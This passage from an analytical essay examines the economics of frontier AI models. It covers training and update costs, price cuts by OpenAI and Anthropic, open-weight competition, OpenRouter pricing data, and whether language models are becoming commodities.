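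The low total probably underestimates the cost for a developer without existing tools and tests. Thomson Reuters spent about $40 million on the first version of a much smaller model. Neither the low nor the high total includes licences for new text or the cost of updating several models at once. Even so, the high total is only about a ninth of what OpenAI spent on research in 2025, so staying current seems unlikely to account for most of that spending. danaris is right that the industry can't stop training altogether, but the training it has to do is fairly cheap.

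### How long an old model would keep earning

A developer that only updated its model would soon have to charge less for it. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, lists the two companies' price changes between June and September 2026. These are prices per million tokens:

| Model family | Earlier version | Input / output / cached input | Version in late September | Input / output / cached input |
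|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 / $0.10 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 / $0.01 |
| GPT Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 / $0.50 | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 / $0.10 |
| Claude Opus | Opus 5 | $5 / $25 / $0.50 | Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 / $0.20 |
| Claude Fable | Fable 5 | $10 / $50 / $1 | Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 / $0.25 |

The cached price matters a lot for coding agents, because they reread the whole conversation at every step. Woolf estimates that Opus 5.5 costs 40% to 60% less to use than Opus 5, which came out two months earlier. Anthropic said the new model takes less computing to serve and that its price reflects this.

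Updating a model with new text doesn't make it cheaper to run, because the old weights largely fix how much computing it needs for each token. Suppose a developer sells a model's output for $1 and spends 50 cents serving it. If rivals release more efficient models and the market price falls by 40%, the developer's gross profit drops from 50 cents to 10. Better chips and serving software would also cut the old model's costs, so the actual drop would be smaller.

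A developer also has little time to earn money from a model before rivals catch up. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic typically release a new model every eight weeks. A company that stopped improving its best model could expect to be two releases behind its main rival when open-weight models caught up.

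If every developer stopped at the same time, none would fall behind. Their models would remain useful with modest upkeep, and the companies could pay for slow improvements out of their profits. But each company would then have a strong incentive to improve its models faster than the others.

### Who gains if updating is cheap

Cheap updating also helps anyone who adapts an open-weight model. Qwen3.5, the base of Thomson Reuters' model, has 17 billion active weights. Training it on a trillion new tokens would cost between $140,000 and $760,000 in chips. A cloud provider could do that every year and share the result with all its customers, even if Alibaba stopped updating the model. So up-to-date knowledge does little to protect a closed model from free competitors.

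Those competitors are already much cheaper. *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026) uses "maxxing" to refer to companies' new enthusiasm for saving money. In July 2026, about 750,000 words of output cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable, $15 from Kimi K3, $4.40 from GLM-5.2 and 87 cents from DeepSeek V4 Pro. Companies can also save by using expensive models only for the hardest parts of a job. Cursor put the cost of building a web browser at just over $10,000 with GPT-5.5 alone, but $1,339 when it split the work between its own Composer model and Claude Opus 4.8. Cursor sells Composer, so it had an incentive to publicize that comparison.

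The technology analyst Patience (2026) points out in *Edition 15* that an open-weight model can push prices down without winning many customers. OpenAI's 80% price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna in July is a likely example. Woolf notes that Luna, at its old price, would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. Business customers at a conference covered in The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* also credited open models and cheaper releases with keeping their costs down.

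### The case that models are becoming a commodity

A commodity is a product, such as coal or steel, that is much the same whoever sells it. Competition usually pushes its price down towards the cost of producing one more unit. For a language model, that is roughly the cost of the computing to answer one more request. A price at that level would cover the computing but leave nothing for research.

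In *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, Dubach compares leading AI developers with the big American steelmakers of the 1960s. Small, cheap mills first took over the market for rebar, the lowest-quality steel. The big companies gave it up with little regret because their other products were more profitable, but the small mills gradually took over those markets too. Dubach expects cheap open-weight models to move up the market in the same way.

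Customers of an AI company can leave even more easily than customers of a steelmaker. Dubach says switching often takes two lines of code, because most providers accept requests in the same format. The main exception is customers with fine-tuned models, which they usually can't move to another provider. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform and so giving up most of this advantage in keeping customers.

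Recent reports suggest that large customers use this freedom. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a report that the software company Rippling moved its coding work from Anthropic to OpenAI, which has offered deep discounts to win customers. Two customers provided around a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Patience, so losing either could hurt the company badly.

Imitation makes the problem worse. A competitor can copy some of a leading model's abilities by training its own model on the leading model's answers, without repeating the research. This is easier if the leading model stays the same for a long time, so a developer that cuts back to upkeep to save money makes its model easier to copy and gives competitors more time to catch up.

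Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, argues in his post *A Change in AI Strategy* that models have already become commodities, citing a 41% fall in prices and a 50% rise in token use. If both figures describe the same market, total spending fell by about 11% (0.59 × 1.5 = 0.885). But Woolf cites data from the cloud company Vercel showing that customers' total spending rose even as the price per token fell by more than half. Anthropic's revenue also grew by 47% in the third quarter. According to figures Nolan reports, the company lost $600 million to price cuts and discounts, equivalent to 3.5% of that quarter's revenue.

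### What could keep prices up

Nicolas agrees that any particular model soon becomes a commodity, but argues that the company making the best one can still charge more. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models, a million tokens from closed models cost $0.52 on average in October 2026, compared with $0.084 from open-weight models. Closed models therefore cost more than six times as much, up from 4.3 times in January. They made up 30% of the tokens that customers paid for but 72% of the spending.

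The same figures are less comforting for closed developers than they first appear:

| OpenRouter, paid use | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a million closed-model tokens | $1.21 | $0.52 |
| Price of a million open-model tokens | $0.28 | $0.084 |
| Closed models' share of tokens | 68% | 30% |
| Closed models' share of spending | about 90% | about 72% |

The January share of spending is calculated by multiplying each group's price by its share of tokens. Closed models kept their higher price, but their share of tokens fell a lot. One plausible explanation is that customers moved their easy work to open models and kept closed ones for difficult tasks. That could make the average closed model look more expensive even if the amount customers will pay for a given model hasn't changed.

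OpenRouter's customers are also unusually likely to shop around. Nicolas puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of corporate AI spending at 86%, up from 67% a year earlier. He cites readings of Anthropic's accounts that put its gross margin between 65% and 85%, depending on how free users and payments to cloud partners are counted. Companies selling a true commodity don't have margins like that. But this argument applies only to developers that keep improving their models, because customers pay the higher price for whichever model is ahead.

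A good product could keep customers for longer. Google has released an agent that chooses between its own Gemini models and Claude for each job. Patience argues that the company making that choice controls the relationship with the customer. Tunguz advises AI companies to control the product people use, sell rivals' models through it, and collect data on which model does each job best. That would protect a company's revenue, but much less of that revenue would depend on the company having trained the model.

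In other markets, low prices don't always mean low profits. Amazon's cloud business has cut prices 134 times since 2006, yet its operating margin reached a record 39.5% in early 2025. Dubach attributes the margin to years of building services that customers find hard to leave, and doubts that companies selling access to a model can do the same.

Cheap updating might make it harder for customers to switch developers. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that models which keep learning while in use could have this effect. Suppose an assistant learned a company's software, its staff's habits and the reasons behind past decisions, and stored them in weights held by the developer. The company would lose much of that knowledge if it left. The developer's advantage would be weaker if the company could export the underlying documents and conversations and train another model on them, which would also be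 cheap.

A shortage of chips can protect large developers too, because a free model is little use to a company that can't get the computing to run it. A group of banks and investment firms has agreed to fund a company that will lease Broadcom's chips to Anthropic. Dina reports that Broadcom will absorb losses on the $63 billion deal if Anthropic defaults. Few new companies could get terms like those. But a shortage also raises a leading developer's costs, as it did when Anthropic had to buy computing at short notice.

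### If starting over keeps getting cheaper

If old weights instead can't be kept competitive, every developer will have to start over regularly. This may favor companies that can afford large training runs less than it seems to, because the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. At the sixfold yearly rate estimated earlier, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $55 million in four months, $17 million in a year and less than $3 million in two years.

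A company willing to stay four months behind could then save $45 million on the training run and avoid much of the research. If final runs take 10% to 23% of research computing, as they did at the companies studied earlier, a $100 million run implies total research computing costs of about $435 million to $1 billion. The leader has to recover its extra spending from the value of its four-month lead.

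A richer company can still use the same savings to train a better model instead of a cheaper one. That keeps it ahead as long as enough customers will pay for the difference. For work that last year's model already does well enough, falling training costs mostly help newcomers and customers.

How much a newcomer saves depends on whether it can learn the leader's methods. If the methods become public within months, the newcomer gets them almost for free, but if the leader keeps them secret, other companies have to repeat the experiments, including many that fail. If every company had to train each new model from scratch, knowing how to do so would therefore protect a company much better than owning an existing model.
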